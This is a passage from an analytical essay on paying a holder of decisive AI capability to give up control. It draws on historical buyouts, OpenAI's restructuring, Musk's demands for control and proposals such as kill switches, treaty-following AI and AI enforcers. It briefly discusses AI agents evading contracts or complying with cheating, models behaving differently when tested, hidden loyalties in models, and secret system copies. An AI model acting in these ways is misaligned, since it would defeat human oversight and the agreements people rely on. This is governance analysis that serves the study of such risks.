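The payer's greater strength, a second possible explanation, can't explain why some buyers kept paying and others didn't, because the payer was already stronger than the sellers in every case. It does explain why the sellers accepted and often why they got so little. The Scottish lords had to take whatever the judges awarded, while the Irish patrons, who could vote the union down and nearly had, got the market price. Greater strength also made promises easier to break after the sale. Japan made the exchange of stipends compulsory three years after introducing conscription, when it no longer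 needed samurai to fight for it. This is a bad sign for anyone selling to a government that will have AI to do the work of soldiers and officials.

The sellers' place in the new order is a more promising explanation of whether they kept their payments. Scottish lords and Irish landowners sat in the parliament that paid them. Japan's lords became peers and bankers, and were well placed to make sure the government honoured its bonds, whereas ordinary samurai had no representatives when it abolished their stipends. In India, a minority in the upper house saved the princes' privy purses by a single vote in 1970, but the same house passed the amendment abolishing them in 1971, after Indira Gandhi's landslide in the lower house elections. As in the democracies that Albertus and Menaldo studied, the sellers were protected while they retained power.

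However, the sellers who had the most influence in the new order were also the ones who got a single payment, so these four cases cannot show which of the two mattered. Scotland is some evidence that influence mattered, since Parliament could have refused to pay once the courts were gone. Japan is some evidence that the form of payment mattered. Influence and a single payment probably worked together, because a seller who is paid once needs influence only until the money arrives.

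India and Japan also show a danger in handing over power in stages. Fearon's model suggests that small steps can keep a bargain peaceful, and these steps mostly did. But each step left the sellers weaker when the government demanded the next. The princes gave up control of three areas of government in 1947, their states by 1949, their ceremonial posts in 1956 and their privy purses in 1971. Japan's lords lost their governorships two years after getting them. A company head who transfers her data centres one at a time would need part of the payment with each transfer, because each would leave her less able to object.

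### A seller stronger than the state

All these sellers faced a state that could have taken their rights without paying. Britain had just crushed a rebellion when it bought out the Scottish lords, and another when it bought out the Irish patrons. Japan's government had troops in Tokyo, and India used force against Hyderabad when its prince refused to join. Compensation was cheaper and quieter for the state than confiscation, and much better for the sellers. The cases are therefore a reasonable guide to buying out an AI company that regulators could still close. They give very little reason to think that a holder with a decisive advantage would sell, because no court could impose a valuation on her and she would not face the threat of confiscation that made £152,000 acceptable in Scotland.

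She would also be selling something different. A regality or a borough seat was a legal right, and it ended when Parliament abolished it, because sheriffs stopped enforcing the lord's judgments and the speaker stopped admitting the patron's members. The seller of an AI system could keep a secret copy, which would work whether or not anyone recognised her right to use it. The samurai are a closer parallel, since they had weapons and military training that no statute could abolish, and the government had to fight a war to find out how effective these still were.

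The Indian princes eventually lost their privy purses, but for a while they were able to protect them by taking the government to court, standing for election and lobbying members of parliament. A former holder of decisive AI capabilities could do the same only if the buyer still obeyed judges and held elections after acquiring a power that no Indian government ever had.

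## What AI companies and their leaders have done about money and control

The people who run and finance AI companies have bargained over money and votes for years, and in one case investors, lawyers and regulators had to put a value on control of a company. None of these companies had a decisive advantage, and courts and governments could still overrule them.

### A charity that owned an AI company

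OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it had raised only $130 million of the $1 billion it wanted in donations, so it set up a company under the charity and sought investors. It capped their returns, in some cases at 100 times what they put in, and any returns above the caps would go to the charity. The charity's board, whose legal duty was to humanity, also governed the company.

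In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Employees and investors revolted, and he was back within five days. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, an interview by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, points out that the employees all had a financial interest in the company, so few people were left to stand up for the charity. The episode suggests that someone who buys out a holder could acquire every legal right over the company and find that its engineers still follow the seller.

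The episode also alarmed investors. In October 2024 they invested another $6.6 billion, on terms that let them ask for the money back if OpenAI did not become an ordinary for-profit company within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed that the company control its own operations, while the charity kept a minority of the shares and made grants for health care, education and science.

In effect, the company would buy out the charity. This is the reverse of paying a holder to give up control, because the seller was a charity bound to serve the public and the buyer was a private company. The charity was also in a weak bargaining position, since Altman had replaced most of the directors who opposed him, according to Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*. But the law protected it, because a charity may not sell an asset for less than it is worth, and the attorneys general of California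 and Delaware could block the deal.

### Putting a price on control

Astral Codex Ten uses invented numbers to explain how a company short of cash could buy OpenAI from the charity that controls it. Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the charity's control and $100 billion without it. A new company offers the charity 40% of its shares in exchange for OpenAI. After the sale those shares are worth $40 billion, so the charity is $10 billion better off and the other shareholders have $60 billion in new value.

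This is a small-scale example of the political Coase theorem, because the gain from transferring control pays for the transfer. But the example includes only gains to shareholders. If the charity would have used its control to stop the company from doing something profitable and dangerous, part of the $70 billion comes from the company's freedom to do it, and the people it endangers receive nothing.

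On this reasoning, a fair price lies between what the company is worth with the charity in control and what it is worth without it. The first reported figure, in October 2024, was at least 25% of the new company, or $37.5 billion. By January 2025, the reported figure was about $30 billion.

In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owned a rival, offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI and promised to match any higher bid. Altman declined at once and offered to buy Twitter for a tenth of the sum. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* interprets the bid as an attempt to obstruct the restructuring. Even a bid with no chance of success could do that, because directors who turned down $97.4 billion would have trouble convincing regulators that $40 billion was a fair price. Astral Codex Ten suggests they could answer that keeping Musk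 away from AGI was worth losing $57 billion. That answer would have been reasonable, but it would also have committed them to valuing control of OpenAI at far more than the sums they were considering.

Obsolete also estimates the price from ordinary takeovers. Someone buying a whole company usually pays 20–30% extra for control, and occasionally as much as 70%. At the $300 billion valuation that OpenAI was then discussing with investors, a premium of 20–70% would be $60 billion to $210 billion. Buyers pay this premium because they expect to run the business more profitably, so it is weak evidence of what a person would pay to govern other people, or would demand to stop governing them.

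### Why critics thought no sum was enough

The campaign group Encode argued in a court brief that control over the development of AGI was a "priceless" asset that OpenAI's charity should not sell at all. It relied on OpenAI's own claims that AGI will be built only once and that money may then lose its value. If so, Encode argued, a charity that sells control for money has made a poor exchange.

Wiblin makes a more practical argument. The charity existed to influence how AGI arrives, and its position inside a leading developer let it do so directly. Foundations with similar aims have found it hard to spend more than a few billion dollars well, so even hundreds of billions in grants might buy less influence than the charity already had. Shares would be worse than cash, because the charity might not be able to sell them until after the important decisions had been made. Chan Loui agrees that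 the charity would lose "not a numerical amount" but a rare position.

The same reasoning could lead a holder to refuse a buyout. A holder who believes she is the person most likely to make advanced AI go well will see money as a weak substitute for control, however little she cares about luxury or status. Many AI companies describe their purpose in such terms. Their leaders may be sincere, or may find it a flattering reason to stay in charge, but a buyer would face the same refusal either way.

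Chan Loui nevertheless thought selling might be the charity's best option, since the failed dismissal of Altman suggested it had already lost control in practice. OpenAI also argued that it could not pursue the mission without more capital, and told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed away because of the charity's role. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubted that capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment seriously limited OpenAI's ability to raise money, and thought its real aim was to escape the duty to benefit humanity.

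### What the attorneys general obtained

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the decision followed discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Ten days later, in a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said the charity would control the new company and own a large part of it. The restructuring went through on 28 October. The table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compares the three versions.

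| | Before | Proposed in December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's power over the company | Management of the company | Votes of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors; can halt a model's release on safety grounds |
| Must the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Right to govern AGI | Reserved for the charity | None | None beyond the powers above |
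| Charity's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The warrant entitles the charity to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft got about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors got the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft could also have blocked the plan. It gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, according to Fortune (2025).

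The $130 billion paid to the charity is more than three times the first reported offer and a third more than Musk's bid. Most of the increase over the first offer came from growth in the company's value rather than from bargaining. The first offer was at least 25% of a company worth about $150 billion, and the final one was 26% of a company worth $500 billion. Musk's bid may have helped to reverse the fall to $30 billion, but so may the attorneys general, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

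The attorneys general did more for the charity's control than for its share of the money. Under the conditions listed in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025), the charity's safety committee can stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. These terms make the outcome closer to a partial sale than to the complete buyout OpenAI first proposed.

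The charity may have little real control over the company. The two had the same directors, except for the chair of the safety committee, so the charity's directors were mostly appointing themselves to the company's board. Two-thirds of the other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the charity's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business. Before the final terms were known, the law professor Jill Horwitz asked in Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025) how a charity that only appointed people could keep a company to its purpose.

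The attorneys general act as an outside check on the directors. They can sue if the charity neglects its mission, they meet the company's senior executives every quarter, and they must get 21 days' notice of any change that narrows the charity's rights. A holder who sold to a public body would want somebody with similar powers over the buyer, but those powers would work only if the buyer obeyed courts, as OpenAI does.

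The charity also lost its claim to profits above the caps. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the final stake badly underpaid the charity. He thought it should have received 20–40% of the company for giving up control alone, before counting the lost profits. A later article in Obsolete considers a scenario, based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates, in which AGI makes OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. The charity would have received nearly all of that under the caps, while a 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added.

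OpenAI introduced the caps in 2019, when profits on that scale seemed remote and investors gave up little by accepting them. Altman said OpenAI dropped them because they suited a world with one dominant AGI project, whereas there were now many good companies. Obsolete replies that investors would hardly have fought to remove the caps unless they saw a real chance of reaching them. In the same deal, OpenAI also dropped its promise that the charity would govern AGI. Early agreements with AI developers are attractive because developers give up little by making promises while nobody knows who will win, but OpenAI abandoned both of these promises before anyone had won.

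Musk had meanwhile sued, accusing Altman of betraying the charity's purpose and asking the court to remove him. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and it did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune (2026). PBS reported that the judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI could properly exchange the charity's powers for shares.

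### What Musk has asked for

Musk's lawsuit also produced evidence about how much control he had wanted. In September 2017, when OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit company, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would "change quickly". He proposed a board that might grow to 16 members, on which he would have 25% influence, his "min comfort level". OpenAI (2024) selected and published these emails while fighting him in court, so the record may be incomplete.

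Altman's 2026 testimony makes Musk's demands sound more extreme. He said Musk first suggested taking 90% of the equity and always wanted a majority, according to DW. He added that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When asked what would happen to his control when he died, Musk reportedly said it might pass to his children. Altman was a defendant with a strong interest in this account, but the emails support part of it. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk at the time that they feared he would keep absolute control as AGI approached "despite current intent to the contrary". This commitment problem helped end the negotiation.

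More encouragingly for a buyer, Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that they had not resisted Musk's demands earlier because they were thinking about their financial return and felt that their equity was "good enough, so why worry?" They believed they might be building AGI, yet came close to letting someone else control it, partly because they expected to be rich. By OpenAI's account, it offered Musk shares several times after he left, and he declined them. His refusal is consistent with wanting control more than money, though he may also have declined because taking the shares would have lent his name to a company he had come to oppose.

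In January 2024, Musk named the same 25% figure in a public dispute with Tesla, the carmaker he runs. He wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about a quarter of the votes. He described that share as enough to be influential but not so much that others couldn't overturn him. He said he would have accepted a special class of voting shares but had been told that Tesla could not create one after going public.

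In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award that could give Elon Musk roughly another 12% of the company, worth up to about $1 trillion if Tesla meets every target. On an earnings call the month before, Musk had said he didn't want to build a "robot army" and then have shareholders remove him. He said he wanted a strong influence over that army and was not going to spend the money.

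Ordinary shares carry both money and votes, so the award alone doesn't show which he valued. His willingness to take special voting shares is better evidence that he wanted the votes, and he has named a similar figure in two negotiations more than six years apart. But these statements come from a man asking for the largest pay award in corporate history, and fear of losing control of a robot army sounds more respectable than wanting a trillion dollars. A buyer could learn more by offering him the shares without their votes. If he means what he says, he would want to keep some power, perhaps a quarter of the seats on whatever body took over, and a large payment would not persuade him to leave altogether.

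### Leaders who already have the votes

Other leaders have kept control of their companies and can still raise money by selling shares. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of its shares, because his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, with about an eighth of its shares. Zuckerberg could sell nearly a third of his shares and still have a majority of the votes, and Page and Brin can sell their non-voting shares without losing any votes.

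The stock market helps little in estimating that price. Alphabet's voting and non-voting shares trade for nearly the same amount because an ordinary investor's vote can't change anything while the founders have a majority of the votes. The founders' votes are valuable, but they aren't traded on an exchange.

Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, even though he controlled its day-to-day decisions. His case shows that a buyer can't judge a leader's control from a list of shareholders. It doesn't prove that he preferred power to money, because he was already rich from other investments and might have expected shares later.

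Anthropic's founders gave away some control before the company was worth much. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members choose their own successors, has the right to pick three of the company's five directors. Astral Codex Ten reported that, as of early 2025, the trust was short of members and overdue in choosing directors, and that a large enough majority of shareholders could overrule it. The founders weren't paid for this arrangement, which suggests that some leaders will accept limits while they are still unsure of success. The trust had not yet had reason to test its power against theirs.

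### Shares for the public

Altman's proposed 5% stake for US sovereign funds would transfer income but very little control, because a shareholder with 5% of the votes can't block much. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, so its 5% would be worth about $43 billion. Company leaders would in effect be paying the public to leave them in charge, as they would under the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise to share extreme profits.

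Senator Sanders's 50% tax would transfer both money and control, and would take about $426 billion in stock from OpenAI alone. But half of a company's stock doesn't always carry half of its votes. At Meta or Alphabet, the power of the public commission holding the shares would depend on whether it received ordinary shares or the founders' shares, which carry extra votes.

President Trump has shown some sympathy for public stakes, as the title of Lichtenberg's article on Sanders's bill suggests, and his administration's deals in other industries illustrate two ways to design them. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, which gave the government hardly any control because it got no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. In June it had approved the sale of US Steel in return for a "golden share", which carries no claim on profits but lets the president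 veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI company would be cheaper than a stake like the one in Intel and closer to the control that the buyer in a buyout wants, but the company's leaders would still run the system from day to day.

A public stake may also make a government less willing to restrain the company. Not For Private Gain raises this worry about the charity's warrant, which pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold and so rewards speed. A government that relied on dividends from AI companies would have a similar reason to allow the release of a risky model.

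### Accepting limits without payment

OpenAI's charter, which the new company adopted as a condition of the restructuring, promises that OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. The other project must share OpenAI's values and care about safety. If OpenAI kept this promise, it would give up the chance of a decisive advantage without asking for anything in return. However, Not For Private Gain notes that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, so it may not be legally binding. OpenAI would also have to decide for itself that a rival was ahead and trustworthy.

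In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei went further and asked for legal limits on all leading AI developers, including his own company. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had backed his earlier call for a slowdown.

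Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", an accusation that established companies are asking for rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Leading companies might also gain public trust by asking for rules, or hope to write them before somebody less friendly does. The plan fits the accusation in some ways, since a large company can easily pay for evaluators. The power to block training fits it less well, because it would most restrict whoever had the strongest model, and a hostile government could use it against Anthropic.

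A leader may sincerely want limits and also want them to suit the company. The regulations that leaders have called for would bind rivals too, so the calls show a willingness to slow down together, and they require no sacrifice from the companies until a law passes. In California, leaders' statements and their companies' conduct have already differed. Altman wrote that he had told the attorney general that OpenAI would not threaten to leave the state if sued, while its executives were telling The Wall Street Journal that it might leave if the restructuring failed, according to Obsolete.

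A leader who accepts legal limits gives up less control than one who sells it. Under Amodei's plan, he would still run Anthropic and decide everything the law did not forbid. But a holder who had supported a government veto over her training runs would have conceded that her control should have limits, and a buyer might find her easier to approach than someone who had fought every rule.

### When the state doesn't pay

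The Pentagon has shown that a government can try to get what it wants from an AI company without buying the company. In 2026 Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

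The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A seller who kept some power over her system, even just to make sure that the buyer paid, could face the same argument. The dispute also gives a company's leaders reason to expect less if they refuse to deal, so they might accept a lower price. But they may also conclude that a government that punishes a supplier for setting conditions would not keep its promises to a former owner.

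Anthropic responded by going to court and, after losing, asking for a rehearing. OpenAI negotiated with two state officials because they could have stopped its restructuring. A holder with a decisive advantage would not need to go to court or negotiate.

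## Proposals for making an AI-era bargain hold

The parties to a buyout could sign before anyone is strong enough to ignore courts and regulators, or they could create an enforcer that stays strong enough to uphold the bargain. Neither approach has made much progress. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement on AI.

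### Signing before anyone has won

An early agreement comes under strain once one side has clearly won. Forethought suggests that two powers could grow in proportion so that neither pulls ahead, with each monitoring the other and answering small violations with small reprisals. This works if each can see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear arsenals relied on satellites and on-site inspections for this kind of monitoring. Inspectors could also count data centres, but better algorithms would not show up in satellite images.

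The agreement could also cover less. Forethought imagines a first deal that divides only the resources likely to be useful within twenty years, with a promise to negotiate the rest near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because the signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. A short term also limits the damage if the leaders who sign have misjudged their own interests. But if one side is much stronger when the agreement ends, it will negotiate a much better deal, and the weaker side will lose most of the insurance the first agreement gave it. Since both sides can foresee this, they may spend the last years racing for a better position, and the agreement may collapse before it expires. A company head who sold her control for twenty years of immunity would be even worse off, because in year twenty she would have nothing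 left to bargain with.

Payment is another difficulty. An escrow agent holds money until both sides have done what they promised, but most of the wealth that AI might create doesn't exist yet, so it can't be put in escrow. Suppose a government promises the company head 1% of new wealth, which eventually comes to $50 trillion, and can put $50 billion in escrow today. That secures a tenth of her $500 billion share, and she has to trust the government for the rest. Courts may not help her much, since in most common-law countries people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

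Forethought argues that the size of this problem depends on how governments distribute the new resources. If they auction them, money set aside today can buy a share later. Such auctions are more plausible than they sound, since people treated the idea of auctioning radio spectrum as a joke before the first American auction raised more than $600 million. If governments instead give every citizen an equal claim, today's money, including anything in escrow, may become a small fraction of all wealth. If nobody may own the resources, a buyer can promise little except political influence. A buyer can avoid these problems by paying in assets that already exist. That could satisfy a holder who wants comfort and safety, but not one who wants a fixed share of everything.

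### Systems that bind their owners

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union apparently built Dead Hand, a system that could launch a retaliatory nuclear strike with very little human involvement. Forethought suggests that AI could do something similar much more precisely, imposing a small penalty for a small breach even if its owner no longer wanted to. An owner could also use such a system to penalise itself. For example, the public body that buys out the company head could install one that shuts down the body's own data centres if it misses a payment. She could then give up all her power and still have a way to punish a default.

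She would have to be sure that the device worked as the buyer claimed. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways AI systems might make binding promises to one another and finds potentially serious drawbacks in all of them. Even a system that is completely open to inspection may have changed something in its surroundings before the inspectors arrived. The public body might, for instance, have a second set of data centres that the device can't reach. Simple automatic devices are easier to check, but they can't represent a complicated contract, and they can misfire. Nuclear warning systems, for example, have nearly caused mistaken launches because of unusual weather. A record of paying small instalments on time is weak evidence that the buyer will pay a large one later, because a buyer that means to cheat would also pay while the stakes are low.

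A switch that somebody else holds would be harder to fake. Davidson proposes kill switches to protect an agreement in which the United States shares its AI with allies, who could destroy American data centres if it withdrew access. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a milder version in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Each of *M* countries uses a cryptographic key to sign regular messages, and the data centres run only while messages arrive from at least *N* countries. With seven countries and a threshold of five, any three can halt the data centres by withholding their messages, but one or two can't. Whoever guards the data centres could rewire them to ignore the messages or move the system elsewhere, and the other countries might not notice until they tried to stop it.

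### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states use AI agents that obey instructions except where obeying would violate a particular treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, the agent would look for provisions that might apply, consider their plausible readings, and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk was too high, it would refuse. States have often rejected arms control because inspectors would see too much, and building the limits into the agents could reduce the need for inspection. It might also make promises to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable, which would help a seller who depends on a stronger buyer.

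The proposal builds on law-following AI, an idea that the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and others developed partly because they worried about AI "henchmen" that are loyal to their owners but indifferent to the law. If the public body told such agents to save money, they might find a way out of the company head's contract without anyone asking them to break it. Human officials sometimes refuse such work, leak it to the press, or fear being prosecuted for it. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people became more dishonest when they delegated tasks to AI, and machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. Such agents are also a problem for an honest public body, because outsiders can't tell whether it ordered the breach.

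Getting an AI agent to understand the treaty may be easier than finding out how it reaches its conclusions. In 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. Some received near-perfect scores, although judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis pressed AI models on how they had identified rules of customary international law, the models could describe the correct method but had not used it. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

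Even if the agents work, inspectors must confirm that the state is using the same ones they tested. The state could also give a forbidden task to another department, whose agents the treaty doesn't cover. The company head would probably learn of this only when her payments stopped or the police arrived.

### An enforcer with its own weapons

Rivals could build an enforcer together so that they don't have to trust each other's systems. Forethought imagines the United States and China creating an impartial, AI-controlled military force strong enough to deter either from breaking an agreement. Such a force has never been feasible with human soldiers, because an enforcer strong enough to be useful is also a prime target for capture. Forethought thinks AI might avoid this problem, since the two countries would design its motives together and could perhaps make them tamper-proof and easy to check.

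*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay that credits its central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, predicts that rival states would want AI to enforce a settlement between them. States keep armies because each fears what its neighbours would do if it disarmed. If AI could hold weapons under fixed rules, and no state was sure of winning, each would do better to give up its military power for whatever settlement it could get. This would be a buyout in which everyone sells at once, similar to the American states handing military power to a federal government. Leaders might come to trust the AI enforcer because AI would already be running much of their armed forces and economies, and they would not need to trust it completely if the alternative was a pre-emptive war.

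*Freeing Thucydides* accepts that one side may outgrow the others before they reach a settlement. A reader of the essay adds that the fear of losing could become intolerable before there is an agreement, and "the situation ends in fire". On this view, the outcome depends on whether AI makes agreement easier before it lets someone take everything.

Verification might also fail. A system's files don't show how it will behave, someone could sabotage an enforcer that both sides had trained, and the tools for checking need to be checked too. *Freeing Thucydides* replies that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative. AI systems could help by inspecting each other's files or training a successor together. How much verification is enough depends on each side's odds of winning. In Forethought's example of two powers with logarithmic utility, suppose a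 cheated side is left with 1 unit. For a side with even odds, an equal split is worth accepting if it has at least a 54% chance of being kept. A side with a 90% chance of winning needs that chance to be at least 97%. The reply is therefore good early in a race but poor near the end, when one side is likely to win.

A party could also surrender its weapons but keep a copy of the AI that designed them. The copy could sit on a drive for years without the maintenance and crew that a hidden missile needs. The enforcer would have to watch every large computing site for as long as the copy might be dangerous.

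An AI institution could also enforce a bargain. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how people might build one. They would align an AI with a written constitution, give it the power to enforce that constitution, store copies of the AI in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted.

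Copies can also vote. Suppose five of them judge a case and each has a 1% chance of having drifted. If they drift independently, a majority will be wrong only about once in 100,000 cases. But if a developer had hidden a loyalty in the original, all five copies would have it, and reloading the original would restore it. *AGI and Lock-in* also acknowledges that nobody has yet solved how to give advanced AI the goals its designers intend.

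An enforcer this durable could make a mistake permanent. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that leaders whose AI was loyal to them personally could take everything from everyone else and have the enforcer preserve the result. In a buyout, the enforcer might keep protecting a seller after new evidence showed that she had killed people.

Forethought suggests two safeguards for early agreements. The parties could let a later AI model cancel any deal that was unwise given what people knew when they signed it, or society could cap the share of future wealth that anyone may sign away, perhaps at 10%. In Russia in the 1990s, most citizens held vouchers for shares of national wealth and quickly sold them for trivial sums. A cap would have limited their losses. It would do little harm to an honest seller of control, but she would fear a power to cancel. She might accept that power if a deal could be cancelled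 only because of something she had concealed.

### Pledging the profits in advance

Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise to give a large share of any extreme future profits to good causes. They would sign while such profits still seemed remote, so the promise would cost them little. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models whether companies would join and stay in.

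In the model, each company has some level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a company down, so the winner is the company with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much companies mind a rival's victory. When everyone's capability is public, a leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so disaster is most likely when the lead is small and *e* is large.

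With a clause, the winner gives away a share of the prize, and both winner and losers get some satisfaction from the good causes it funds. Losing then matters less, so companies take fewer risks to avoid it. The table uses the model's formulas with *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.2, and the assumption that companies value a dollar given away at 70% of a dollar kept.

| | Chance of avoiding disaster | Value to the leader | Value to its rival |
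|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Winner gives away 68% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Winner gives away everything | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Bova and colleagues study a clause under which competing AI companies pledge to donate a share of their money. It takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company is bound alone. They find that companies that learn each other's strength rarely want to leave, and that companies are generally more willing to join when the race is more dangerous. In their standard case, two companies that don't yet know who is ahead would both pledge everything if they valued donations at about 60% or more of money kept. The leader does best by giving away 68%, the smallest share that makes the race completely safe. If it had already pledged everything, it would want to weaken the clause but not abolish it.

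These results don't extend to a holder with a decisive advantage. With *e* = 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can be completely safe and still win, so the clause only costs it money. The finding that companies stay also applies only during the race. Once the leader in the table has won safely, it would get 1 by keeping everything and 0.80 by honouring the pledge. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. It could also cheat less openly, by having an obedient AI move the profits into companies that never signed. Even a winner that paid in full would still control the system.

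### Separating votes from profits

Bostrom's open global investment model would divide control as well. People and governments around the world could buy shares in the leading AI companies, which the host country would regulate. In one illustration, all shares earn profits, but Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A shares. The others might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI, and some Class C shares could go to founders and other key parties.

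The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it. To make that promise easier to believe, the company could put data centres and copies of its files in several countries, so that no single government could seize everything. Wealthy and politically powerful people would also own shares, which would give them a reason to oppose a seizure. Bostrom prefers this arrangement to a new international body because property law is already well established. Every shareholder would notice a seizure, but an automated state might no longer need their cooperation.

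The model would make a later buyout simpler. A buyer could pay the founder to exchange her Class C shares for Class A shares, which would leave her income intact and remove nearly all her votes. She would then hold the same asset as millions of other people, much as the samurai held the same bonds as banks and merchants, so it would be hard to cheat her without cheating them too. But the exchange would have to happen while shareholders' votes still decided what the system did.

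The complaint that the model favours founders is justified under some share structures. If a founder owned 1% of the shares, all Class C, and everyone else had Class A shares, she would have 91% of the votes. Some critics also object to giving a fortune to people they think made the world more dangerous by racing to build AI. Bostrom says that profits and votes should ideally be widely distributed, and ordinary taxes would still apply to the founder's gains.

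Bostrom's other defence is that the realistic alternatives are worse. A project owned by the United States alone would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, he puts such a project at about 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. This comparison works for profits, but it ignores differences in voting rights between shares, so it doesn't address the complaint about founders' control.

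### A buyout step by step

Suppose the company head is ahead of her rivals, but regulators could still close her company. Control is worth $40 billion to her, and the public body offers $50 billion and immunity for everything she discloses. Banks in several countries hold the money in bonds and shares. Independent arbitrators decide whether she has kept her side of the agreement. If they rule against her, the remaining money goes to charity, so the public body gains nothing by accusing her falsely.

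| Step | What happens | Paid to her | Left in escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer deposits the money and enacts the immunity | – | $50 billion |
| 2 | Inspectors count her machines, study the training records and test the system for hidden loyalties | $2 billion | $48 billion |
| 3 | Nine of her ten data centres change hands, one at a time | $18 billion | $30 billion |
| 4 | She hands over the files, the passwords and the last data centre | – | $30 billion |
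| 5 | Inspectors look for copies over the next five years | $30 billion in stages | – |

She is certain to receive $20 billion before step 4. If *p* is the chance that the escrow will pay the remaining $30 billion, the deal is worth 20 + 30*p* billion dollars to her. She will sign if this is at least $40 billion, so *p* must be at least two-thirds.

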